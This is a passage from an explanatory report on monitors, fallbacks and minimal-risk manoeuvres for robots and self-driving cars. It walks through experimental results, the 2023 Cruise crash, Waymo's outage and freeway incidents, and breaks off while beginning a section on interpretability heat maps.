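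### Reaching a minimal risk condition

Automated cars need a more deliberate response than an immediate stop. When a car cannot or should not continue its trip, it should perform a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop in a suitable place. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, argue that braking without analysing the surroundings is not a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if the car happens to end up somewhere safe. In earlier simulations, some of the same researchers found that braking in a straight line on an urban road could be unsafe because of the car behind.

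The manoeuvre may therefore need steering, brakes, power and a reliable view of the lanes and traffic, even though something has already failed. One way to provide this is a separate system built only for the manoeuvre and independent of the normal driving software.

"Minimal" means the lowest risk available, which may still be unacceptable. Kröger and Brettin compare stopping places and usually expect the least risk on a freeway's hard shoulder. Stopping in a freeway lane is much worse because other vehicles approach at high speed, while stopping in a city lane is less critical. They suggest that a car should perhaps not drive in places where its only possible stop would be too dangerous, even if its software can handle the driving. A May 2026 amendment to draft UN rules, listed by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with the weaker term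 "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

### Handing over to a person

A person can sometimes resolve a situation that the software cannot, but needs time to understand it. In the freeway example handover takes 300 metres, so it cannot work for a chain 50 metres ahead. Handover suits problems the car can foresee, such as the end of its permitted area, but only if the car can drive safely until the person is ready.

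The person may also fail to respond, as the operator in Tempe did. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary of new UN rules by the security company Autocrypt, a system that relies on a "fallback user" must check that this person is ready before transferring control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state, so handover doesn't remove the need for an automatic fallback.

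A remote operator can help a self-driving car in two ways. In remote assistance, the operator gives information or advice, such as a route around roadworks, and the car still drives itself. In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes over a radio link. Assistance is less sensitive to short delays, but it requires software that can still drive the car safely.

Brettin and colleagues consider a car that calls a remote operator because it cannot drive through a construction site alone. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, which is now in surroundings its software was not built for. They propose allowing remote operation only where the car can reach a minimal risk condition without the operator.

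The operator also depends on the car's sensors, which may give an incomplete picture after a perception failure. Kröger and Brettin add that operators may have to look after several vehicles and respond suddenly after long periods with little to do. The researchers consider mistakes likely, but expect experience to reduce them. Handover is easier for a robot that can safely wait, like the ones in the KnowNo tests that asked which object a person meant.

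### Returning to normal

The simplest rule is to end a fallback when the condition that triggered it no longer holds. In *SEVI* (2026), a recovery behaviour takes over when the robot's proposed action exceeds a limit on risk or uncertainty, and the normal behaviour resumes once its proposed actions are back within those limits.

A single threshold can make a robot switch back and forth between normal operation and its fallback. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the uncertainty score in four successive frames is 0.52, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.48. The robot enters and leaves the fallback twice in less than half a second, and a car might brake and accelerate each time. Hysteresis prevents this by using separate thresholds for entering and leaving the fallback. If the robot enters above 0.5 and leaves only below 0.3, the same four scores cause one switch. A wider gap makes behaviour steadier but keeps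 the robot in its fallback for longer, which reduces availability.

Even with hysteresis, a robot may resume its task while the cause of its low confidence is still there. The navigation robot in *InFeR* (2025) responds to unfamiliar scenes by backing up along its path or turning away from the part of the image that looks unfamiliar. Either move could lower the unfamiliarity score with the obstacle still in place. If the robot then headed for its goal again, it might meet the same obstacle and repeat the cycle.

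*DUGM-R* (2026) trains a navigating robot's recovery behaviour to account for what happens after control returns to its normal behaviour. The training rewards both moving to a less risky position and leaving the robot where its normal behaviour can finish the task. Sinha and colleagues take the most cautious approach. Once the fallback has started, their method never returns to normal during that run.

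When a car is in a minimal risk condition, EU rules require its self-checks, an operator or both to confirm that the cause is no longer present. Kröger and Brettin found little more detail in regulations or standards. The operator may have to choose between rejoining traffic, leaving the car where it is and moving it slowly to a better place, all of which carry risks. A car that stopped on the shoulder in heavy rain may be able to drive again when the rain ends, but accelerating back into freeway traffic could be more dangerous than staying put. Moving a damaged car out of a lane could leave it in a worse position if it swerves or loses its connection.

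### Ladders of fallbacks

Because any fallback can fail, engineers often arrange several in a fixed order. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, define a ladder for cases in which a robot's safety checks reject every action it is considering:

1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance.
2. Reverse along the recent path to the last place where an acceptable action existed.
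3. Plan again, with more candidate actions and a shorter time horizon.
4. Call a person to take over remotely, and save the sensor data for later analysis.

The robot tries each fallback in turn until one succeeds. Stopping first makes sense for a warehouse robot, which can plan its next move while standing still. A self-driving car on a freeway would normally need to slow down and look for a shoulder before stopping in its lane. In either case, a fallback is of little use if it depends on the same sensor, network or connection that made the previous one fail.

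Zhong and colleagues want researchers to report how often a robot reaches each rung alongside its collision rate, since a robot can avoid collisions by stopping constantly. Researchers can also use these rates to estimate how much work the fallback creates for other people. If 100 robots each call for help once every two hours, and each call takes three minutes, the calls add up to 150 minutes of work per hour, enough to keep two and a half operators busy without a break. If fog doubled the number of calls, two or three operators could not keep up, and some robots would have to wait wherever they had stopped.

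## Does adding a monitor and a fallback make the whole robot safer?

A robot with a monitor and a fallback can still have an accident if the monitor misses a failure or the fallback doesn't work. The safeguards can also cause new accidents when a false alarm triggers the fallback in a safe situation.

### How much each part contributes

Suppose a robot's perception fails 100 times, and each failure would cause an accident if nothing intervened. The monitor misses 10% of the failures, and the fallback fails to prevent an accident in 20% of the other 90. That leaves 28 accidents, 10 from missed failures and 18 from failed fallbacks. In this example, halving the fallback's failure rate would prevent more accidents than halving the monitor's miss rate, leaving 19 instead of 24.

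False alarms add to the total:

accidents = N · (m + (1 − m) · f) + A · h

Here N is the number of failures, m is the share the monitor misses, and f is the share of detected failures in which the fallback doesn't help. A is the number of false alarms, and h is the chance that the fallback causes an accident when nothing was wrong. Suppose the 100 failures occur in a million situations, and the monitor raises false alarms in 1% of the others, or about 10,000. If the fallback causes an accident in one in 1,000 of these, the total number of accidents rises from 28 to 38. If it causes one in every 100, the total is 128, and the robot would be safer without the monitor.

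If lowering the alarm threshold halved the misses but doubled the false alarms, the total would be 44 accidents instead of 38. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) gives real figures for this trade-off. Its failure detector for robot arms caught 80% of failed runs with a false-alarm rate of 2.0%. With a lower threshold, it caught 96%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 6.1%.

Several recent tests suggest that the fallback is often the weaker part. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined 30 simulated drives that failed despite a monitor and a fallback. The fallback had started in all 30 but could not prevent the failure. In *Body and Soul* (2026), Soddy and colleagues predicted a robot model's failures early, but none of the four interventions they tried reliably improved its success.

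In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how many failures could still have been prevented. They saved the state of a simulated robot arm every few steps, then restarted it many times from each saved state. In one set of tests, 66 runs had failed. Only 14 of them had a saved state from which the arm had at least an even chance of succeeding by carrying on. The number rose to 34 when the researchers also allowed a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, put down what it was holding and drew back. In the other 32 runs, neither response gave the arm an even chance from any saved state, so an earlier alarm would not have helped much. In some other conditions, the script made recovery less likely.

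### A fallback that barely moves

In *Centaur*, Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) tested an uncertainty-triggered fallback on 12,146 moments from recorded drives. At each moment, a planner called Hydra-MDP scores 8,192 possible trajectories for the next four seconds and picks the best. One of their uncertainty measures groups a sample of these trajectories by direction and computes the entropy of the scores across directions. If the uncertainty passes a threshold, the fallback replaces the planner's choice with the most similar of 20 fixed trajectories. The researchers chose these 20 for their high average scores over many scenes, so they were not tailored to the road ahead.

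The benchmark combines several scores, each out of 100 and written here as a fraction:

overall = no at-fault collision × staying on the road × (5 · time to collision + 2 · comfort + 5 · progress) / 12

The results for the fallback cover four uncertainty measures:

| | Planner alone | With fallback | With test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 98.4 | 99.1 to 99.7 | 99.5 |
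| Progress | 86.5 | 8.2 to 13.2 | 85.9 |
| Overall | 90.3 | 63.1 to 65.9 | 92.6 |

The fallback removed about 45% to 80% of the shortfall in the collision score, but the car hardly moved. Two other planners showed the same pattern. Under the scoring formula, a car that made no progress but was otherwise perfect would score 58.

Test-time training, the method that Sima and colleagues propose, responds to uncertainty by slightly changing the planner's weights so that high scores concentrate in fewer directions. This improved the collision score almost as much as the fallback did and barely reduced progress. Since the same uncertainty measure worked well with this response, the collapse in progress under the fallback came from how the car reacted to uncertainty. However, test-time training may not change a choice the planner makes with confidence.

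The test is weaker evidence about fallbacks in general. The fixed trajectories were a baseline for the researchers' own method, and a fallback that looked for a clear lane or a gap in traffic might have let the car make more progress. The test was also open-loop, so a car that slowed down at one moment did not start the next at a lower speed.

The published figures are also hard to reconcile. In a separate comparison, the alarm caught 62.8% of failures and classified 73.6% of moments correctly. Failures made up 15.6% of moments, which implies that the alarm sounded in about 30% of all moments. The planner would then have kept its own trajectory in the other 70%, and average progress should have stayed above 50, but it fell to 8. The direction of the result is clear, but its size may not be typical of a fallback that takes over only when an alarm sounds.

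### Braking on alarm in dangerous scenarios

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RiskMonitor, which predicts a specific error by estimating whether the planned path will bring the car within a metre of another road user. One version uses only the planner's internal features. A second also compares the planned path with the positions the planner predicts for other road users.

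In an open-loop test on recorded drives, the second version reached an AUROC of 0.90 with a planner called UniAD. The first version and an ensemble of five planners both reached 0.82, and Monte Carlo dropout reached 0.64. The ensemble did this well only because its score was the share of members that found an overlap between their own plan and another vehicle. When the researchers instead used the distance between the five planned endpoints as the score, the AUROC fell to 0.60. That distance shows how much the members disagree about where to go, which has little to do with whether something is in the way.

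Even the better version raised many false alarms. At one false alarm every two minutes, it detected between 34% and 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. At one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. The recordings lasted 50 minutes in total, too short to test a rate such as one false alarm per hour.

Xiong and colleagues then connected the alarm to the brakes in a closed-loop simulator, which generates new camera images as the car moves. At the first alarm, the car braked to a standstill and stayed there until the run ended. They compared both versions with a simple rule that brakes when the planner's own predictions show an overlap. The collision rates, with 50 runs of each of 20 scenarios, were:

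| | No monitor | Simple rule | Internal features only | Features and positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Vehicle from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

Braking when a monitor raised an alarm cut the average collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7% in scenes absent from that monitor's training data. But the simple rule achieved three-quarters of this reduction without a learned monitor. UniAD had often already predicted the collision and kept driving. The learned monitors helped most with oncoming vehicles, where the rule prevented almost no collisions.

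The researchers did not measure how much unnecessary stops would disrupt normal driving. All the scenarios were built to be dangerous, so stopping unnecessarily did not count against the car. When they set the thresholds, the better version raised alarms at between 6% and 20% of safe planning steps. Even at 6%, a car would have a false alarm about once every 16 safe steps, and with this fallback the first one would end the trip. The rate might be lower on ordinary roads, but nobody can tell from these tests. Xiong and colleagues call the braking policy a proof of concept and do not claim it is ready for real roads.

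The monitor also often misses collisions with objects that the planner has not detected, because it has no position for them to compare with the planned path. Such collisions made up between 11% and 21% of those in the recorded data. With UniAD and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the better version of the monitor caught 79% of the collisions with detected objects but only 18% of those with undetected ones.

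### Walking without the camera

*PROOF* separates the contribution of the fallback from that of the monitor. The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot with an accurate map of the ground, but hid the map at random so that the robot also learned to walk by touch and balance. They then trained a second network to imitate this behaviour using a depth camera. During this stage they corrupted some of the images, and a small part of the network, the gate, learned to block the camera input when this happened. One of the gate's inputs is the variance of the terrain estimate.

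They tested three versions under strong visual corruption, with 100 runs on each kind of ground:

| | No training without vision | Trained fallback, no gate | Trained fallback and gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough ground | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Uphill | 0% | 79% | 99% |
| Downhill | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Up stairs | 0% | 73% | 95% |
| Down stairs | 0% | 91% | 100% |

The trained fallback raised average success from 0% to 85%, and adding the gate raised it to 99%. Without the gate, the robot had learned to give corrupted images little weight, but they could still disturb its steps. The gate prevented most of the remaining failures, but it relied on the robot already being able to walk without seeing.

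The gate rarely raised false alarms, closing on only 0.3% to 0.4% of good images. It missed 3% of corrupted images when the corruption was of a kind used in training, but 24% when it was one of two new kinds, stripes and oval reflections. The success rates above come from tests with stronger forms of the familiar kinds, so they may be too optimistic for unfamiliar ones.

The researchers also tested a real robot with a covered lens, a torch, a waving mirror, motion blur, blank images and random noise. They ran five trials of each condition on flat ground and on stairs, at commanded speeds of 0, 0.5 and 1 m/s. The robot succeeded in 173 of the 180 trials, but in 60 of these it was only commanded to stand still. All seven failures happened while it was moving on stairs. Five were with motion blur, which reduced success on stairs to 60% at 0.5 m/s and 40% at 1 m/s. These rates are rough estimates,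 since a robot that succeeds in all five trials could still have a true success rate of about 55%. The hardware tests did not include a version without the gate, so they show that the whole system works but not how much the gate adds.

The researchers state that the variance is a relative signal, not calibrated to the error in the terrain estimate or the probability that the image is corrupted. It also rises for reasons other than corruption. When the robot jumped over a gap with a clear view, the variance rose sharply in mid-air because the edge had left the camera's field of view, so a simple threshold might have shut out a working camera. The fallback is also limited. A robot that cannot see a gap cannot prepare to jump it, so the corruption tests left out gaps, beams and high platforms.

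### Giving a simulated driver perfect knowledge of its errors

Real uncertainty estimates are imperfect, so a disappointing result may come from the estimate or from how the robot uses it. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) removed the first possibility in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* Their simulated driver follows two cars along a straight 150-metre road and controls only the throttle and brake. It receives an overhead map of the road, from which the researchers delete some of the other cars. In one version, the driver also receives exact information about which cars are missing.

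The driver learned by trial and error. It earned rewards for speed and for reaching the end, and lost points for a collision or for taking too long. The researchers trained one driver with the information about missing cars and one without it, then tested each in 60 runs in which the errors kept changing:

| | Without information | With information |
|---|---|---|
| Average duration | 3,818 steps | 2,516 steps |
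| Share of braking actions | 70% | 57% |
| Average distance to the car in front | 38 m | 29 m |
| Average distance travelled | 133 m | 116 m |
| Reached the end | 58% | 33% |

The informed driver covered about a third more ground per step and slowed down when the map hid every other car, but it reached the end much less often. The appendix gives it lower completion rates in all five test conditions, including the one with a correct map. Its failed runs could have ended in collisions or exceeded the time limit, but since its runs were also shorter, many of the additional failures were probably collisions. The abstract nonetheless concludes that the informed driver generally finishes faster while accounting for risks.

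The informed driver also earned about 16% less reward in the changing conditions, although it had been trained to maximise that reward. An ideal learner could have ignored the extra information and done at least as well as the other driver, so this result points to a problem with training. Another training run might have produced a different driver. There were always other cars on this road, so an empty map was a sign of trouble even without the extra information, and the uninformed driver braked 95% of the time when it saw one.

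The experiment shows that even perfect knowledge of perception errors need not make driving safer, though it does not show that such knowledge makes driving more dangerous. A driver can use the knowledge to slow down when its map is wrong or to speed up when the map is right, and a reward for speed encourages speeding up.

### Why the results differ

The four experiments differ most in what the robot could still do after an alarm. The robot in *PROOF* continued its task, so an unnecessary switch did little harm. The car in *Centaur* lost almost all its progress, and the one that used RiskMonitor ended its trip. Grabowsky and colleagues provided no separate fallback, so the driver had to find its own response.

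The results also depend on how many of the test runs were dangerous. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, UniAD collided in 64% of the runs without a monitor, so stopping was usually the right decision. Most of the moments in *Centaur* were ordinary driving, where stopping was usually wrong, and the benchmark counted lost progress. If Xiong and colleagues had included ordinary trips and scored progress, their braking policy might have performed much more like the fallback in *Centaur*.

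Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues express this as a break-even point for a robot arm that stops and starts again after each alarm. In simplified form, acting on alarms is worthwhile if:

false-alarm rate < (p / (1 − p)) · d · saving / cost

Here p is the share of runs that would fail, and d is the share of those failures that the monitor detects. The saving is the time gained by stopping a failed run early, and the cost is the time lost by restarting a run that would have succeeded. If 10% of runs fail, the monitor detects all of them, and the saving is a fifth of the cost, the limit on the false-alarm rate is 2.2%. In the main tests, the limit for an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately was between 2.0% and 3.3%. A simple monitor set to a false-alarm rate of about 5% made the robot slower overall than if it had ignored every alarm.

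This calculation includes time and restarts, but not broken objects or injuries. More false alarms are acceptable when failures are more serious or the response to an alarm is less disruptive, as in the formula for alarm thresholds.

Giving a robot more fallback options can also help. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that checks each planned path and, if it rejects them all, checks other manoeuvres, such as braking, creeping forward, steering round an obstacle or reversing, before the car moves. In closed-loop simulation, this raised the success rates of three driving models, mainly by preventing collisions. In some cases, the car avoided a collision but got stuck because no manoeuvre passed the checks.

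### What a fair test must report

A fair test runs the same situations with and without the safeguards, and also with each part alone. The versions of *PROOF* without a fallback or a gate help with this, as does the simple braking rule in the RiskMonitor tests. Another useful comparison is a robot that falls back at arbitrary times. *Dual Stress* (2026) reports that braking at the alarm prevented 82 of 85 simulated collisions, but notes that the same braking has not yet been tested at times without an alarm. If braking at arbitrary times prevented nearly as many collisions, little of the benefit would be due to the alarm.

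The test must also include enough ordinary situations to measure false alarms. In simulations of objects entering a car's path, the emergency braking system in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) failed to brake in 24.2% of the collisions that an ideal system could have avoided. It braked unnecessarily in 799 of 71,497 harmless situations, or 1.12%. The first figure is more informative for leaving out unavoidable collisions, but the number of those still matters, since a better fallback or an earlier alarm might prevent some of them.

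None of the interventions in that study caused a collision. This is useful evidence about h, the harm from false alarms, but 799 unnecessary stops without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of about one in 270 stops. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 unnecessary stops without a collision. The simulation would also have to include realistic traffic behind the car, because that is where a sudden stop does most of its harm.

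Evaluations need to report collision rates alongside measures of useful work, such as the share of routes completed and the time taken, which Bansal and colleagues report. Guerin and colleagues assess the monitor in a similar way, using Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost, but a test of the whole robot also needs the share of correct alarms after which the fallback failed. Without that figure, engineers cannot tell whether to work on the 10 accidents the monitor missed or the 18 the fallback did not prevent.

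## What has happened when driverless cars fell back on public roads?

Simulations of a fallback usually leave out much of what matters when a car stops in a city, such as people on the ground, fire engines trying to get past and remote staff busy with other cars. Public roads include all of these, but companies don't run the same trips with and without the safeguard, so the evidence comes from accident reports, recall filings, company statements and the press.

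### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the events in a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and released with parts blacked out:

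| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer, at 19 mph |
| 0 | It hits her, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A monitor registers a fault and orders a stop |
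| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented it, but judged that a human driver would probably also have hit her. It concluded that an alert human would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

The attempt to pull over was a fallback. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, says that the software chose its response to each collision based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car pulled out of traffic to reach a minimal risk condition. In others it stayed where it was, which is what it should have done after this collision.

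Two errors made the car move after the impact. The software located the impact using the positions of objects it had tracked just before. The pedestrian was so low and close that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and chose the milder response. That response allowed the car to stop in the outermost lane, where it already was, but the edge of the lane was wrong on its map, so it set off to find another place to stop.

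The published text does not indicate that the software estimated how likely its "side impact" finding was to be wrong. Such an estimate may have existed, since Cruise blacked out much of the material on perception, but if so, it did not prevent the car from moving. The software did have a cautious default for uncertainty about what the car had hit, though not for uncertainty about where the pedestrian was. It treated anything the car hit that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person. Exponent therefore concluded that, although the software had lost its steady classification of the pedestrian, this made no difference to what the car did after the impact.

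The car also had a monitor for malfunctions, with five "degraded states". The mildest was a harmless fault that could wait until the end of the shift, and the most serious was a total loss of the main driving system, which required a quick stop in the lane. The car was in none of these states before the crash. Exponent found no sign of failed hardware or software, and a malfunction monitor does not detect wrong outputs from parts that are working.

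This monitor ended the dragging, though nobody had designed it for that. The pedestrian's body disturbed the wheels' rotation, and the monitor registered the mismatch as a fault. The car could otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), a safety analysis of the published reports.

Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but they had no chance to intervene because the car had stood still for only about a twentieth of a second and was already pulling over. According to interview notes, one operator saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps". Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw.

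Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff after any collision, even if it blocks the road. Koopman also suggests that heavy criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that moved so soon after a collision. There is no direct evidence for this, but waiting after a collision conflicts with keeping the road clear.

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and developed an update that would have kept the car stationary. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles, so at that rate Cruise would have expected between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions. Road testing alone was therefore unlikely to reveal the problem beforehand.

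### Many cars stopping at once

A stopped car is unlikely to run anyone over, so a stop can look like a success even when it blocks an ambulance. Koopman notes that Cruise's cars had repeatedly interfered with emergency crews and blocked streets in San Francisco before the October crash. In August 2023, a long line of them stopped in the city's North Beach district. Published accounts rarely make clear why such cars stopped. The cause could be low confidence, a lost connection or a faulty sensor.

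On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm this. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for an answer on already jammed streets.

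Remote assistance works well when cars need help at different times. Suppose 20 operators each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they handle 40 a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If a power cut raises that to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, a car that asks for help has 300 others ahead of it and waits seven and a half minutes, probably at a junction.

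According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. This is hard to organise if the software and the remote staff treat each car as a separate case.

These confirmation requests come closest, of the cases here, to a fallback triggered by uncertainty. But Waymo has not explained what triggers a request, which could be a low confidence score or a fixed rule for certain situations. Its account also omits the number of requests, how long the cars waited and how often the operator's answer differed from what the car would have done on its own. That last figure would show how much the checks added to safety.

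Waymo paused its service during the power cut, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups. It has since started giving them information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It said it had introduced the checks as a precaution in its early deployment and was adapting them to a larger fleet. Like raising an alarm threshold, the change should reduce unnecessary waiting, but a car may now cross in some situations where an operator would have told it to wait.

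After robotaxis blocked first responders in Texas, the state drew up rules that require licences and emergency response plans and strengthen the oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). An emergency plan can settle questions that no single car's fallback can, such as who moves twenty stopped cars out of the way of a fire engine.

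### Cars that kept going

In other cases, a car did not stop or turn away when it should have. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted in May 2026, says that on faster roads a Waymo car might detect a flooded lane that it possibly could not cross, but only slow down instead of stopping.

The filing describes the lane as "potentially untraversable", which suggests that the software could detect a hazard with less than full certainty, but the defect description mentions no uncertainty score. Waymo shrank the operational design domain while it worked on a permanent remedy. It tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's reply.

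Closed freeway lanes were a more persistent problem. The Washington Times (2026) lists one case in the Phoenix area on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. According to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the company's safety committee began reviewing them the next day and restricted freeway driving until other measures were in place. Even so, seven Waymo cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May.

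The seven cars' shared error is less surprising than the same error by seven human drivers would be, because cars that run the same software are likely to misjudge the same cones in the same way. Similarly, the members of an ensemble can all miss the same chain.

Waymo then issued a recall in June over construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. As with Waymo's earlier recall over chains and gates, the description covers both a failure to detect and a failure to react.

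From 16 June, Waymo updated the software to detect construction zones and avoid entering them, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Freeway rides resumed later in the year. But at least eight more incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

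Waymo released another update on 6 November. Wilkins writes that three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later. But in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dates an incident with three cars on US Route 101 to 5 November. If this is the same incident, it happened before the update and is not evidence that the update failed.

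On 6 November a Waymo car also tried to get past a police "traffic break" on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars in a traffic break weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo car to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

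The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets but kept operating on city streets. The ban stays in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. According to Potter, this means that its cars must reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

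On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. An earlier filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a similar fault in cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Although these were ordinary stops in traffic rather than fallbacks, the cars made the same kind of mistake as the Cruise car, which stopped correctly and then moved too soon.

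None of these accounts of the closed-lane incidents mentions a confidence score or an alarm, so they do not show whether Waymo's software was wrong with high confidence or registered some uncertainty that the planner did not act on.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars may have these faults and still crash less often than people do. In November 2026, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* reported on an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Potter also cites a company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

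Waymo's own analysis compares how often its cars are in injury crashes with an estimate for human drivers over the same distance. For every 100 such crashes estimated for human drivers, Waymo's cars had 18. The result depends on how well the human estimate matches the roads Waymo uses and the kinds of crash Waymo counts. Waymo expanded its service onto freeways only in 2025, so most of the miles probably come from other roads, and the figure may be a poor guide to freeway safety.

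The 82% reduction is large, but it reflects the whole service, not just the fallback. A Waymo car has sensors on all sides and never drives drunk or looks at a phone, and the company chooses where it operates. Waymo attributes the improvement to fewer crashes caused by "human impairment, distraction, or error". These advantages could account for much of the difference even if the cars had no uncertainty estimates. Waymo would need a simulation or a closed track to measure safely what the fallback adds.

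Injury-crash rates also leave out most of the incidents described above. The rate does not change when a car delays an ambulance or drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone. Even a fault that injures people can be hard to spot in these rates. At the rate Cruise estimated for its own defect, 270 million miles would produce about 3 to 27 dangerous collisions, and the cars could still compare favourably with human drivers overall.

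Companies rarely publish how often their cars fall back. Recall filings describe the failures, but a car that pulls over safely and later drives on usually leaves no public record. Ten harmful stops would be alarming among 100 fallbacks and much less so among 100,000. Without the total number of fallbacks, outsiders cannot work out how often a fallback fails, how many alarms are false or how much the safeguard reduces availability.

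The public record also depends on what companies choose to report. By the morning after the San Francisco crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise left this out of its first two written reports to NHTSA and included it only in the third, a month after the crash. By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the DMV said the company had not told it about the dragging. The law firm that investigated for Cruise did not find that staff had set out to mislead regulators. Staff had played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging, but did not point it out, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly.

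## What is an interpretability layer, and how is it supposed to support accountability?

After the San Francisco crash, Exponent's engineers had to reconstruct from Cruise's data why the car had moved off again. An interpretability layer is meant to make such explanations routinely available by presenting a robot's decisions in a form people can inspect.

Suppose the car in the side road at dusk brakes for the chain. The main kinds of explanation might produce these outputs:

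| Kind | Possible output | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Bright patches on the two posts, a faint one on the chain | What the network took them for |
| Named concepts | Post 0.9, barrier 0.6, open road 0.2 | Which pixels led to these scores |
| Intermediate output | A map with an obstacle 30 metres ahead | Whether the obstacle caused the braking |
| Surrogate model | "Brake if an obstacle is within 40 metres and speed is above 10 m/s" | Whether the real planner follows this rule |
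| Written reason | "Slowing because the road ahead is blocked" | Whether the sentence had any effect on the braking |

### Heat maps of influential pixels

A heat map colours the camera image by how much each region influenced an output, such as a braking score of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gradient-based methods calculate how much the score would change if part of the input changed slightly. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, describe one of them, Grad-CAM, as widely used. It works on the feature maps A(k), which are the grids of numbers into which a late layer of the network has condensed the image:

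w(k) = average slope of the braking score with respect to the values in A(k)

heat = max(0, Σ w(k) · A(k)), summed over all feature maps k

If one feature map has high values at the posts, and raising those values would raise the braking score, the method highlights the posts. It needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. But if the network has reduced an image 2,000 pixels wide to a grid of 60 columns, each cell is about 33 pixels across, so a thin chain shares its cells with the tarmac behind it.

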